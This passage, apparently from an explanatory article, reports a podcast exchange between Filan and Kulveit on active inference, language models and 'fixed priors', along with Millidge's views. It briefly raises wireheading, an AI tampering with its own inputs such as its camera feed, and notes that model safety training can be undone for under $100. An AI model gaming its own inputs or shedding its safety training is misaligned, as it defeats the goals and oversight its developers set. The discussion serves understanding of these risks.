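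Alignment researchers call it wireheading when an agent satisfies its goal by tampering with its own inputs. Kulveit used the word himself, and said that people might fall into such traps more often if convincing illusions were easier to make. That may well be true, and an AI that could edit its own camera feed could make such illusions very easily. Filan's question would then be about safety rather than understanding the theory.

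Two of his other questions were about the language model paper. In one, he asked why a model doesn't already close the loop between action and perception when it writes a word and then reads it back. Kulveit said it sort of does, but only within a conversation, because what happens there doesn't normally change the model's training. Tschantz had raised almost the same point under the forum post a year earlier.

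Filan also asked where a language model's fixed priors are, meaning the expectations that resist change and work as goals in this theory. Kulveit called "fixed priors" a "super unfortunate choice of terminology" and suggested that the later stages of training, which teach a model to act as a helpful assistant, fix some of its beliefs. Filan objected that people can undo a large model's safety training for less than $100, which would be surprising if the training had instilled anything so fundamental. Kulveit largely conceded, saying that a person's fixed priors shape everything they learn from birth, whereas developers add a model's fixed priors afterwards as a patch. Filan had to understand what a fixed prior was supposed to do in order to make this objection.

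Filan also asked why Kulveit preferred active inference to RL. Kulveit described the mathematics much as Millidge does, saying that one can read the equations as RL with some extra terms for tracking information. He said his preference might be aesthetic. He finds active inference easier to use when thinking about a language model's early training, where there is no reward.

Kulveit and Millidge disagree about what to do next. Kulveit wants a theory of agents made of other agents, such as a company and its employees or a cult and its members. He thinks the mathematics around active inference is the most promising starting point, though he says his group doesn't have such a theory yet. Millidge expects most progress on understanding the brain to come from working out its algorithms first and then asking in what sense they are Bayesian.
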